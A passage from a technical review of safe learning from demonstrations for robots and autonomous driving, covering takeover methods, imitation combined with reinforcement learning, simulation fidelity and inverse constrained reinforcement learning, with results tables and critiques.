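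In one task, a robot had to travel along a corridor 2.5 metres wide while avoiding obstacles and people, with 20 test attempts at each part. It passed fixed obstacles in 85% of attempts, compared with 50% for a clone trained on a similar amount of human data. It passed a person walking nearby in 90% of attempts, compared with 45% for the clone. When someone stepped in front of it, the robot always stopped, while the clone stopped in 60% of attempts. In another task, the four-legged robot followed a person round a sharp turn in every attempt, although nobody had demonstrated such a turn in training. The clone lost track of the person every time.

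Peng and colleagues counted collisions as failures in the corridor tests, so their success rates measure safety better than the success rates for assembly do. However, they also counted getting stuck as a failure without separating the two, and they did not report how many collisions occurred while the real robots were learning. A robot that fails to get past a pedestrian one time in ten is also far from ready to use on a pavement, even if it only gets stuck in some of those cases.

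### Handing the takeovers to a program

Several groups have tried to reduce the operator's work. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) uses the novelty and risk of a situation to decide when to call for help, within a set limit on the operator's time. AutoSERL (Liu et al., July 2026) replaces the operator with geometric rules based on a single demonstration.

AutoSERL compares the arm's position with a section of the demonstrated path and shifts that section forward as the attempt proceeds. If the arm strays more than 2 centimetres from the section, the program guides it back to within 5 millimetres, unless that would move it backwards along the path. The demonstrator kept clear of obstacles, so staying near the path should prevent most collisions. If the arm makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the program moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

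AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks, including plugging in connectors and opening a drawer. With the same training time, SERL, which uses demonstrations but no takeovers, succeeded in at most 20 attempts per task. AutoSERL also learned at least as fast as HIL-SERL on five of the six tasks. Liu et al. measured success, training time and the number of interventions, but not collisions, so the claim that the 2-centimetre rule is safe depends on the argument about the demonstrated path.

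The rules had to stop for the robot to keep improving. In the experiments with a fixed starting position, AutoSERL switches off its guidance after a successful attempt with fewer than ten interventions. When Liu et al. left the guidance on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked at around 19,500 steps and then declined, partly because the policy had come to rely on the corrections. With the normal rule, a policy learned to insert a plug in 54 steps, compared with 99 in the demonstration. However, once the guidance stops, these rules no longer keep the arm near the safe path.

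A demonstrated path also gives limited information about what has gone wrong. *UniIntervene++* (October 2026) describes a ring-moving task in which the gripper closed without catching the ring. AutoSERL returned the arm to the demonstrated path, and the arm continued along it without the ring.

UniIntervene++ instead learns which of three controllers should act: the robot's own policy, a correction towards the demonstrated path, or a hand-written program that can reopen the gripper and try again. A scheduler estimates the value of each choice and is penalized slightly for using the correction or the program. A person can still override all three controllers.

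The scheduler could easily come to rely on the two helpers and never detect that the policy had improved. UniIntervene++ therefore sets aside trial periods in which the policy must act alone. The policy passes a trial if the robot completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along the demonstrated path without straying too far. The periods get longer after several passes and shorter after a safety failure. These trials show what happens when nobody helps, which takeovers hide. The robot's mistakes can also put it at risk during a trial, so the person needs to be ready to step in.

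| Measure, averaged over five tasks | HIL-SERL | AutoSERL | UniIntervene++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after training | 83.67% | 73.67% | 89.67% |
| Training steps under human control | 54.03% | 14.29% | 0.77% |

Human control fell sharply, but some form of assistance still controlled the robot for 56.04% of UniIntervene++'s training steps. The system mostly replaced one kind of assistance with another. Without the hand-written program, success fell to zero on both tasks tested. Much of the knowledge that had come from an operator now came from a programmer, who had to work out the steps of each task beforehand.

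Most of the remaining takeovers happened early in training, when the policy could enter unsafe states. The researchers measured success and human control but did not count unsafe states. An operator who intervenes on fewer than one step in a hundred may still be essential on those steps, and may find it hard to stay alert for them.

### Corrections for larger models

Robot foundation models are networks that learn many tasks from large datasets. HIL-SERL trains a new policy for every task, and Luo and colleagues suggest using the finished policies to generate training data for foundation models. This data would show fast, reliable work but might contain few mistakes and recoveries, so a model that only imitated it could have the same trouble as any cloned policy that leaves the demonstrated path.

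*Recova* (2026) deliberately collects recoveries, but keeps the task and recovery policies separate. A program first causes and diagnoses failures in a simulated copy of the workplace, where they do no damage, and tests ways to recover. When something goes wrong on the real robot, the program uses a learned or programmed recovery, or requests a human demonstration if none fits. Further training on real attempts and demonstrations raised average success from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding the recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, human intervention fell from 87.5% to zero over four rounds. These figures measure reliability and labour, and a recovery after a spill would count as a success.

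### Studies that counted the damage

*Failure-Aware RL* (2026) aims to reduce failures that a person has to fix, such as spilled water or broken glass. Before the robot practises, the method trains a recovery policy and a model that predicts such failures. During training on real robots, this reduced the failures by 73.1% on average and improved performance by 11.3%. The improvement suggests that avoiding failures need not slow learning, perhaps because the robot learns little while it waits for someone to clean up.

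The predictor may also work less well on other tasks. *UniIntervene*, the June 2026 paper that preceded UniIntervene++, tested a rebuilt version of it. That version's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of relevant cases caught, was 0.33 for inserting a memory card and 0.25 for folding a towel. A detector would also score 0.25 if it caught one case in four and raised three false alarms for every correct one. Rivals ran this test and may not have tuned the predictor as carefully as its inventors did, but failures in these tasks are visually subtle and would be hard for any camera-based guard to detect.

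In the doctoral thesis *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, completed at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Padalkar (2026) measured spills, collisions, contact forces and violations of fixed limits in various experiments. One of the thesis's methods uses the differences between demonstrations to decide how much the robot may explore. The robot varies its movements little where the demonstrators all moved in nearly the same way, as they would in a narrow gap, and explores more widely where their paths spread out. PI-SRL, by comparison, added the same amount of noise everywhere. With Padalkar's method, designers can also set hard limits on position that no exploratory action may cross.

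In a simulated passage, this method avoided collisions with the walls and stayed within the limits. A standard method that explored equally in all directions around a demonstrated path often hit the walls and broke the limits. Adding hand-made safety filters to the standard method also prevented this, but the robot then often got stuck at the gap. On a real arm, Padalkar's method learned to join a cable connector in 45 attempts on average while reducing the contact force.

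The variation between demonstrations is only an indirect sign of danger. People may follow the same path out of habit even when there is plenty of room, and the robot then explores less than it safely could. The error is worse when demonstrators vary their movements but only the variations they chose are safe. For example, if some pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot may treat the wide spread between their paths as room to explore and hit the obstacle.

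## Driving: when demonstrations contain almost no accidents

Developers of self-driving cars have far more demonstrations than anyone training a robot arm, but the recordings leave out most of what a learner needs in an emergency. Good drivers brake early, stay near the middle of their lane and leave room around parked cars, so they rarely have to recover from a bad position. Their recordings therefore contain the least data on the states where a wrong action does the most harm, and they do little to prevent compounding error.

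### Inventing the missing mistakes

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) encountered this problem at Waymo, a self-driving car company, and describe it in *ChauffeurNet*. Their neural network receives a top-down picture of the road, with vehicles and pedestrians drawn as boxes, and predicts the car's path over the next two seconds. They trained it on nearly 30 million examples, or about 60 days of continuous driving. The cloned policy could follow lanes and stop at red lights, but on a narrow street it would get stuck behind a parked car or hit it.

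One cause was that the network could predict braking from the car's own recent motion, which was among its inputs. In the recordings, a car that is about to stop at a sign has usually begun to slow down, so a network can learn to brake because the car is already braking. Such a network never starts to brake when it drives by itself. The researchers hid the past motion in half of the examples, so that the network had to use the stop sign in those examples.

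The dangerous states were still missing, so the researchers made some by altering the recordings. They took a stretch of driving, moved the car's position at the midpoint by up to half a metre along each axis, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position to the original end point. Each altered example shows a car out of place and how it can return to its lane.

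Some altered paths run into another vehicle or over a kerb. The researchers kept these and added training losses that penalise such events. For each predicted moment, the collision loss is

(1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y),

where the picture is W pixels wide and H pixels high, B(x, y) is the predicted probability that the car covers a pixel, and Obj(x, y) is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise. If the network gives a probability of 0.6 to each of 50 pixels that a parked car occupies, the sum is 30. On unaltered recordings this loss soon stops teaching anything, because they contain no collisions and a network that stays close to them predicts none.

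When an altered path hits something, the imitation losses still reward the network for following it, which conflicts with the goal of avoiding collisions. The final version therefore ignored the imitation losses on a random half of the examples.

Bansal and colleagues tested each version in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. The plain clone never recovered after starting out of position on a curve. Adding the altered paths let it recover in half the cases, and the final version recovered in every case. The final version hit the parked car in 10% of cases, while every other version hit it about half the time. Behind a slow car, though, the final version twice tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. A version with a uniformly lower weight on imitation did not do this.

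The plain clone predicted the recorded paths more accurately than the final version but drove far worse, so low error on recordings is weak evidence of safety. The final version drove a real car through turns and stop signs, but the researchers judged it not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Their altered recordings cover only the mistakes they thought to invent. They expected exploring rare situations in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning, to be the key to further progress.

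### Imitation plus a simple safety reward

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, took that step at Waymo with a method called BC-SAC. It combines behavioural cloning with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)].

The first term is the expected discounted reward when the policy drives in a simulator. The second is the average log-probability that the policy gives to the human's action in the recorded states, and λ sets the weight on imitation. In practice, training alternated between the two terms, with eight reinforcement learning updates for every imitation update.

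The reward consists of two penalties. One begins when the car comes within 1 metre of another vehicle and grows as the gap closes. The other begins when the car is 1 metre inside the edge of the road and reaches its maximum of 2 when the car is 1 metre beyond the edge. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and 0.7 metres inside the edge gets −0.6 − 0.3 = −0.9. The reward does not cover making progress, obeying traffic lights or driving smoothly, so the policy has to learn these from the demonstrations. This way, the designers don't have to write a reward for good driving in general, which is hard to do.

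The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the difficult ones, the researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 segments with human labels. It predicts whether a segment will end in a collision or a near miss when one of Waymo's planners drives it again in simulation. They ranked 4 million segments by its scores and selected the hardest 1%, 10% and 50%.

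The table shows the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10%. MGAIL is an imitation method that also trains the driving policy in the simulator to produce drives that resemble human ones.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All scenarios | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
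| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (SAC) | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Combination (BC-SAC) | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

(The test set for all scenarios came from a separate collection of recordings, which may be why some of its failure rates are higher than those for the hardest half.)

On the hardest 1% of scenarios, the combination failed 55% less often than cloning, 40% less often than reinforcement learning alone and 38% less often than MGAIL. It failed in roughly 31 of about 1,200 test segments, compared with 69 for cloning, 52 for reinforcement learning alone and 51 for MGAIL. These are averages over only three training runs, and MGAIL's failure rate varied by about a percentage point between runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Across all scenarios, the combination failed 23% less often than cloning and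 slightly more often than MGAIL.

### Why the hardest scenarios gain the most

In ordinary traffic, the imitation term has millions of examples, and a car that copies them stays more than a metre from everything, so the penalties are zero and the reward adds almost nothing. In a rare state, the imitation term has few or no examples, but the simulator can still measure the distance to the nearest vehicle.

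Imitation also penalizes mistakes in different directions equally. A path that passes a pedestrian 30 centimetres too close may be no farther from the human's path than one that passes 30 centimetres too wide. The difference hardly matters where there is plenty of room, but in a tight gap one of them causes a collision. In one test, a pedestrian emerged from a double-parked car and MGAIL hit them, while BC-SAC left enough space. Among 40 failures of each method, MGAIL had 16 minor side-on collisions and 8 departures from the road, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC.

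Results from training on less data support this explanation. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the hardest 1%, cloning's failure rate across all scenarios nearly doubled, from 3.64% to 6.85%. The combination's failure rate rose from 2.81% to 3.38%, presumably because the reward made up for some of the missing demonstrations.

However, the combination drove only 88% as far as the human in the ten seconds, so some of its safety may come from covering less distance. In a smaller experiment, a modest reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety. Driving slowly can also be dangerous. The policy trained by reinforcement learning alone slowed its car in an intersection, and another car hit it from behind.

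### A guardian beside the learner

Another way to get examples of recovery, which ordinary driving lacks, is to let the learner get into trouble while a guardian stands ready to take over. *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) tried this in MetaDrive, a simulator with dense traffic, traffic cones and broken-down vehicles. Its method, EGPO, uses an already trained driving policy as the guardian. The car carries out the learner's proposed action if the guardian would choose that action with at least a set probability, η. Otherwise the guardian drives.

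During a takeover, the program raises its value estimate for the guardian's action and lowers it for the actions the learner would choose. It also counts each step of guardian control as a cost, with a limit of 20 per episode, as in a constrained Markov decision process. Without the limit, the learner drove straight for the edge of the road, because the guardian would then take over and earn the reward. When tested alone, this learner never reached its destination.

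Peng and colleagues prove that the expected discounted number of failures during training is at most

ε/(1 − γ) · (1 + 1/η + γK/(1 − γ)),

where ε is the largest chance that the guardian's own action is unsafe and K measures how many actions the guardian allows. The bound shrinks as the guardian gets safer or stricter, but it is very loose. With ε = 0.001, γ = 0.99, η = 0.05 and five allowed actions, it is about 52, when the most that could possibly occur is 100 and the guardian alone would cause at most 0.1. The proof also assumes that the learner's probability for an action never exceeds 1. This holds for a finite list of actions but can fail for continuous steering, where the relevant quantity is a probability density.

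The experiments were more encouraging. After training, the learner averaged 0.56 collisions per test episode, compared with 1.26 for the guardian, and reached its destination 85% of the time, compared with 86%. Less capable guardians led to more collisions during training and worse learners. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) points out that EGPO assumes a good expert for the same task the agent is learning. A designer who already has such an expert may not need to train a learner.

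A person can act as the guardian instead. In a small trial of EGPO on a single map, a human guardian kept total collisions to about 6 over 15,000 training steps. Two constrained algorithms without a guardian had 285 collisions in 200,000 steps and 453 in 185,000.

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) developed the human version further. Its method, HACO, needs no reward for driving well. It learns which actions are good from the takeovers, as the four-legged and delivery robots later did. The learner also receives a penalty at the start of each takeover, equal to 1 minus the cosine of the angle between its action and the person's, with each action treated as an arrow whose coordinates are steering and acceleration. The penalty is 0 if the two arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite.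 A flat penalty of 1 failed badly. Because people react late, it often punished a learner that had already begun to correct itself, and the resulting policy did not move the car at all.

| Method | Training steps | Collisions in training | Per 1,000 steps | Collisions per test episode | Test success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with a penalty for collisions | 1,000,000 | 2,768 | 2.8 | 0.73 | 82% |
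| SAC with a limit on collisions | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 1.8 | 0.72 | 73% |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 1.0 | 0.79 | 83% |

HACO had about 92 times fewer collisions in training than SAC with a penalty, mostly because it trained in 33 times fewer steps. It had only 2.8 times fewer collisions per step. Once trained, it was no safer than the other two, and the human expert averaged just 0.16 collisions per episode.

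The person controlled the car for 28% of the steps. Training took about 50 minutes, so the car still hit something about every 100 seconds, even though a person could take over. The simulated roads were full of obstacles, but this crash rate would be intolerable on a real road. Li and colleagues also found that their learner drove timidly and yielded too often. The person usually intervened by slowing down, and the learner picked up the same habit.

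### Practising on reconstructed streets

Recent work lets a driving policy practise, and crash, in simulated copies of real streets. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider such practice too dangerous and expensive on real roads. They first trained a policy on 2,000 hours of human driving. They then picked 4,305 risky clips of dense traffic and rebuilt each one with 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small translucent blobs to camera recordings so that a computer can draw the scene from new positions. They had the policy practise in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337.

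The program penalises collisions and large departures from the human's path, and either ends the attempt. It alternates between reinforcement learning in the scenes and further imitation of the recordings. The researchers compared several mixtures of the two methods, all starting from the same imitation training.

| Reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | Test scenes with a collision | Distance from the human's path, relative to imitation only |
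|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 22.9% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13.7% | 1.15 |
| 4 | 8.9% | 1.08 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 14.3% | 1.45 |

The best mixture, with a ratio of 4, had collisions in far fewer scenes than imitation alone (about 30 of 337, compared with about 77). A ratio of 8 had collisions in about 42, so the advantage of 4 over 8 could be chance. The researchers also appear to have chosen the ratio using the test scenes, which would make the best result look somewhat better than it is. Still, continued imitation seems to help with safety as well as with smooth, humanlike driving.

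Imitation and reinforcement learning are hard to balance. In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that reinforcement learning after imitation can make a policy drift from what it learned, and that relying on the imitated policy also limits how good the result can get. They instead train the two methods in parallel branches.

*RAD-2* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the successor to RAD, increased the demonstrations to about 50,000 hours. One network, trained mainly by imitation, proposes several paths, and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, ranks them. On 512 risky clips, the collision rate was 23.4%, compared with 53.3% for a similar planner trained by imitation alone. The rate of collisions that were the car's own fault fell from 26.4% to 9.2%.

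On another set of 256 reconstructed scenes, RAD-2 collided in 25.0% and the original RAD in 28.1%, a difference of about eight scenes. The original RAD's collision rate was about three times the 8.9% from its own test, so a collision rate is hard to interpret without knowing which scenes were used. All these sets consist of clips chosen for their risk, so the figures don't estimate how often a car would crash in normal traffic. Gao and colleagues also report improved perceived safety in tests on a real vehicle, but perceived safety is a weaker measure than a collision rate.

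Larger imitation datasets have not removed the need for reinforcement learning. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that earlier policies trained by large-scale imitation completed none of the long routes in a benchmark on CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and that reinforcement learning improved the results substantially. Recorded crashes can also help. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a 19% better infraction score after adding a component that had learned to recognise collision risk, but virtually no improvement from retraining the driving policy on the new data without that component.

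### When the simulator is wrong

Most of the exploration in this work takes place in simulation, where crashes hurt nobody, but the safety of the finished policy depends on how faithful the simulator is. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), one algorithm had collision rates of 85% to 95% during training in its original setup, which provided perfect information about the surroundings. Replacing only that information with a degraded version closer to what real sensors provide made the policy drive much more cautiously and make shorter trips, which lowered the collision rate to between 31% and 48%.

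Other drivers are harder to simulate than streets. BC-SAC and RAD both learned among vehicles that repeat their recorded movements whatever the learner does. If the learner brakes where the human did not, the car behind drives into it. Such collisions accounted for 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures the researchers examined. Some of these would not happen on a road, where the driver behind would probably brake too, so the simulator may make the policy look worse than it is. Training with replayed traffic can also teach bad habits, such as hurrying to keep up with the recording. *Lao Siji* (2026) describes a car that stops on time, sets off late and is hit from behind by a replayed vehicle. In *PerlAD* (2026), performance improved notably as the share of training scenarios with responsive traffic increased.

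The reconstructed streets are also least reliable away from the recorded path. RAD ends an attempt when the car strays far from this path, partly because the simulated camera images become noisy. Gao and colleagues say their scenes also need better rendering of pedestrians, poor light and views that the cameras never recorded. A policy can therefore practise small recoveries near the human's path, but it gets little useful practice at recovering from serious mistakes.

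Cars already on the road can supply some of the missing states when their drivers take over. *Improving While Deployed* (2026) uses such takeovers to retrain a driving system. In tests on five kinds of difficult scenario, the original system succeeded 70.9% of the time, imitating the takeovers raised this to 75.3%, and the paper's own method reached 81.6%. In one test, a pedestrian walked into the car's path. The original system braked at about 2.5 metres per second squared and hit the pedestrian, while the retrained one braked earlier and harder, at about 3.8, and stopped in time. The takeovers come from mistakes the system made in real traffic, but collecting them means letting an imperfect system drive there and relying on the person behind the wheel to react in time.

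## Learning what is forbidden from what demonstrators avoid

Recordings of careful drivers contain almost no accidents, but they show drivers passing up actions that would have saved time. A driver who is late and still waits behind a cyclist is probably following a rule. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant to recover such rules from demonstrations. It assumes that the designers know the task's reward, such as a short journey, but not its constraints. If demonstrators repeatedly pass up reward they could easily have had, the program infers that something on the higher-reward route is forbidden. An agent can then pursue the reward while respecting the inferred constraint.

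### How the evidence adds up

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put numbers on this inference. They assume that demonstrators favour paths with a high reward but do not always choose the best one. The probability of a path ξ is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the path's total reward and β measures how closely the demonstrators maximise it. Z is the sum of exp(βR) over all permitted paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

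A person crosses a grid of three rows and three columns, from the middle of the left column to the middle of the right column, and loses 1 point per move. The straight route goes through the centre cell and takes two moves. Walls above and below that cell leave only two other routes that don't double back, along the top and bottom rows, and each takes four moves. With β = 1, the straight route has a weight of e⁻² = 0.135 and each detour has a weight of e⁻⁴ = 0.018, so about 79% of people should walk straight across.

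Suppose that nobody does. If the centre cell is allowed, each demonstrator had only a 21% chance of avoiding it, whereas if it is forbidden, the chance was 100%. Each demonstration therefore multiplies the evidence for the constraint by 1/0.213, or about 4.7. In general, if a share p of paths should cross a cell, N independent demonstrations that avoid it multiply the evidence by

(1 / (1 − p))ᴺ.

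| Demonstrations that avoid the cell | Evidence for the constraint | Probability that the cell is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 to 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 103 to 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 2,280 to 1 | 70% |
| 10 | 5.2 million to 1 | 99.98% |

The values in the last column are for a designer who initially gave the cell a 1 in 1,000 chance of being forbidden. Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate constraints as equally likely at the start.

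These figures depend heavily on the demonstrators. If the demonstrators care less about the number of moves, with β = 0.5, five demonstrations give odds of only 73 to 1. Ten walks by one person with a fixed habit are also much weaker evidence than ten walks by different people. If anyone crosses the cell even once, the algorithm rules out the constraint, so one careless demonstrator can cause it to miss a real danger.

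### Forbidding too much

Forbidding everything that no demonstrator did always fits the demonstrations best, but it leaves the agent almost nothing to do. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, choosing the one that removes the largest share of expected paths without contradicting a demonstration. They stop when another constraint would barely reduce the KL divergence between expected and demonstrated paths, which is zero when the two probability distributions are identical. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version of the objective that subtracts a penalty for the number of constraints.

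If half the demonstrators in the grid go over the top and half go along the bottom, forbidding the centre cell makes the predicted routes match the demonstrated ones perfectly, and the algorithm stops. But if all ten take the bottom route because it passes a window, the model still predicts that half will take the top route once the centre is forbidden. Forbidding the top route too would reduce the KL divergence from 0.69 to 0. That reduction exceeds Scobee and Sastry's stopping threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm would forbid a harmless route.

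Something similar may have happened in the researchers' test with people. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor divided into one-foot cells. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle but also wrongly marked three cells outside it as forbidden. In a simulated grid, false constraints became rarer with more demonstrations.

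The simulated grid also had a real constraint that the algorithm missed, a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The task was to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it were allowed. The omission did no harm in this task, but the learned constraints would not stop an agent from making the forbidden move if it later had to travel the other way.

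*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses a stricter argument. If a demonstrator took the most efficient permitted path, every more efficient path must break a constraint. In the small grid, the centre is the only cell on the straight route that no one visited, so it must be forbidden. On a longer route with three unvisited cells, the argument shows only that at least one of them is forbidden. Their method learns a part of the constraint that is guaranteed to be correct, and they analyse how much of the constraint safe demonstrations can reveal.

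### From grid cells to moving robots

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, so a program cannot test every state in turn. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) approximates the system with a table and infers constraints on that table. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) instead train a neural network that scores each combination of state and action from 0 (forbidden) to 1 (allowed).

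The program first trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can while avoiding low-scoring actions. It then raises the scores of steps in the demonstrations and lowers the scores of steps in the agent's runs. These adjustments cancel out where the agent behaves like the demonstrators. The program retrains the agent with the new scores and repeats the cycle. An extra term in the training objective pushes all scores towards 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

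Anwar and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking robots that could move backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden constraint forbade moving more than 3 units back. Both robots learned to obey it and earned about as much reward as the demonstrator. The researchers then applied the constraint learned from one of them, a four-legged "ant", to a different robot with its own task and to an ant with two disabled legs. These robots also reached the demonstrator's level.

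Two simpler classifiers did badly in the transfer test. The robots that used them never broke the constraint, so they would have scored perfectly on a count of violations. But they earned less reward than a robot that ignored constraints altogether, apparently because the classifiers labeled too much as forbidden.

The method learns what is forbidden by letting the agent go where the demonstrators did not. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a bridge with a lion on it. The simulator does not include the lion, so the agent can cross the bridge there, notice that the demonstrator always takes a longer route, and learn to avoid the bridge before it meets the lion. Without a simulator, the agent would have to meet the lion during training. The researchers suggest extending the method to learn from recordings alone, for systems such as industrial plants that are hard to simulate.

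### Forbidden, unrewarding or merely unseen

All these methods assume that demonstrators avoided something because it was forbidden. They may instead have disliked it for a reason that the designer's reward leaves out, like the people who preferred the route with the window. Or they may never have had a reason to do it, in which case the recordings are no evidence of whether it was forbidden.

More demonstrations of the same task help with chance gaps in the data, but they make the error worse if the reward is wrong. For example, if people walk around the centre cell because of a puddle that the reward leaves out, the evidence that the cell is forbidden still grows 4.7-fold with each person. The agent will then always take a needless detour, which is a fairly minor mistake. Treating a forbidden state as merely unseen is much more serious, and more demonstrations of the same task may never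 correct it, because nobody doing that task goes near the danger.

Demonstrations of several tasks are more informative than demonstrations of one. If people with many different destinations all avoid a cell, including some for whom it lies on the shortest route, a preference tied to one destination can't explain it, although a dislike they all share still could. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) gives conditions under which a constraint learned from several tasks keeps an agent safe on new ones. The analysis doesn't account for errors caused by having a limited number of demonstrations.

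### Staying among policies known to be safe

A designer can avoid having to work out why demonstrators acted as they did by allowing only policies that must be safe if the demonstrators were. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called CoCoRL. The demonstrators may have different, unknown goals, but they must all have stayed within the same unknown cost budgets, as in a constrained Markov decision process.

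Each policy has a list of average totals for certain features of its behaviour. For a car, these might be the seconds per trip spent too close to another vehicle and the seconds spent above the speed limit. Suppose three demonstrators average (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 6). A new policy's totals of (1, 3) are a weighted average of theirs, with weights of 25%, 25% and 50%. If every cost is a weighted sum of the features, the new policy's cost is the same weighted average of the demonstrators' costs. None of those exceeds the budget, so their average cannot exceed it either. The safe set consists of all policies whose totals are weighted averages of the demonstrators' totals.

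A policy that averages (3, 3) is outside the set. It may be safe, but it would be unsafe if a rule limited three times the first number plus twice the second to 12. All three demonstrators satisfy this rule, but the new policy's total is 15. Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy outside the set breaks some rule that all the demonstrators satisfy, so no larger set can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions.

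They also prove that inferring a reward, as inverse reinforcement learning does, can fail even with a perfect demonstrator. Suppose a shortcut saves time but has a cost of 1, and the average cost per trip must not exceed 0.5. The best permitted policy takes the shortcut on half of all trips. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must give both routes the same value, so always taking the shortcut is also optimal, at twice the permitted cost.

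CoCoRL's guarantee depends on the choice of features. If the only feature is a car's sideways position, passing an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time gives the same average position as driving straight into it. The proof excludes this case by assuming that costs are weighted sums of the features, and the cost of hitting the obstacle can't be written that way. A designer therefore has to know which features matter for safety, though not the limits on them. The guarantee also covers only average costs, so a permitted policy may still crash.

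Safety of this kind can greatly reduce performance. In a simulated road junction, the search occasionally failed to find any acceptable policy when the safe set was small, so the car stood still in front of the junction and received no reward. Reaching high returns took about 200 demonstrations. The theoretical bound requires more. If the true safe set has ten corners, a 95% chance of losing no reward requires 1,057 demonstrations, even if each demonstrator is optimal for their own goal.

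CoCoRL's policies were consistently safe, including in a test where the car had to go straight but the demonstrators had only turned left or right. They also remained safe when the other drivers became much more aggressive. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances. Reusing the demonstrators' own policies worked well on familiar tasks but much worse on the new one, and it became unsafe among the aggressive drivers.

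### Reward and familiarity in a single value

SafeQIL, which Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) present in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, is less strict. It does not try to identify the constraint. A classifier estimates the probability d that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the program combines the task reward r with a penalty for unfamiliar states:

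R = d · r + (1 − d) · log d.

With a task reward of 1, the combined reward is 0.89 for a state with d = 0.9, 0.15 for one with d = 0.5 and −1.97 for one with d = 0.1. From these combined rewards, the agent learns a single Q-value, or estimated return, for each state and action. An action that leads back to familiar states therefore gets a higher value than one that leads further away, so the agent can learn to recover after it has strayed.

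The program also limits how attractive an unfamiliar state can look. If its Q-value exceeds that of the most similar demonstrated state, training pushes it down. (The printed formula selects the state with the lowest similarity, which contradicts the description and is presumably a slip.)

Papadopoulos and Vouros used keyboard control to record 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks. They compared SafeQIL with ordinary reinforcement learning (SAC), an imitation method (SAC-GAIL) and VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible constraints. Each entry lists the reward, then the safety cost. For the learning methods, both are averages over three training runs.

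| Task | Human | SAC | SAC-GAIL | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 5.3 / 34.2 |
| Circling within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 27.1 / 29.3 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −14.1 / 34.7 | −3.8 / 70.1 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −9.1 / 55.8 | −0.6 / 57.2 |

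SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with SAC. It had the lowest cost of these methods only in the first task. VICRL had lower costs in the last two, but its rewards there were much worse. People completed every task at zero cost, and in three of the four they also earned far more reward than SafeQIL. None of the learning methods reproduced the safe and successful behaviour shown in the demonstrations.

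Three runs are also too few for precise comparisons. SafeQIL's cost in the button-pressing task had a standard deviation of 73, slightly more than its mean. In the goal task, removing the limit on unfamiliar states lowered the average cost from 34.2 to 29.0 but made it vary more between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros take the greater variation as evidence that the limit is useful, though the lower average is evidence against this. All the table's figures come from tests after training, so they exclude the violations that occurred during training.

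### Learning a barrier from observations

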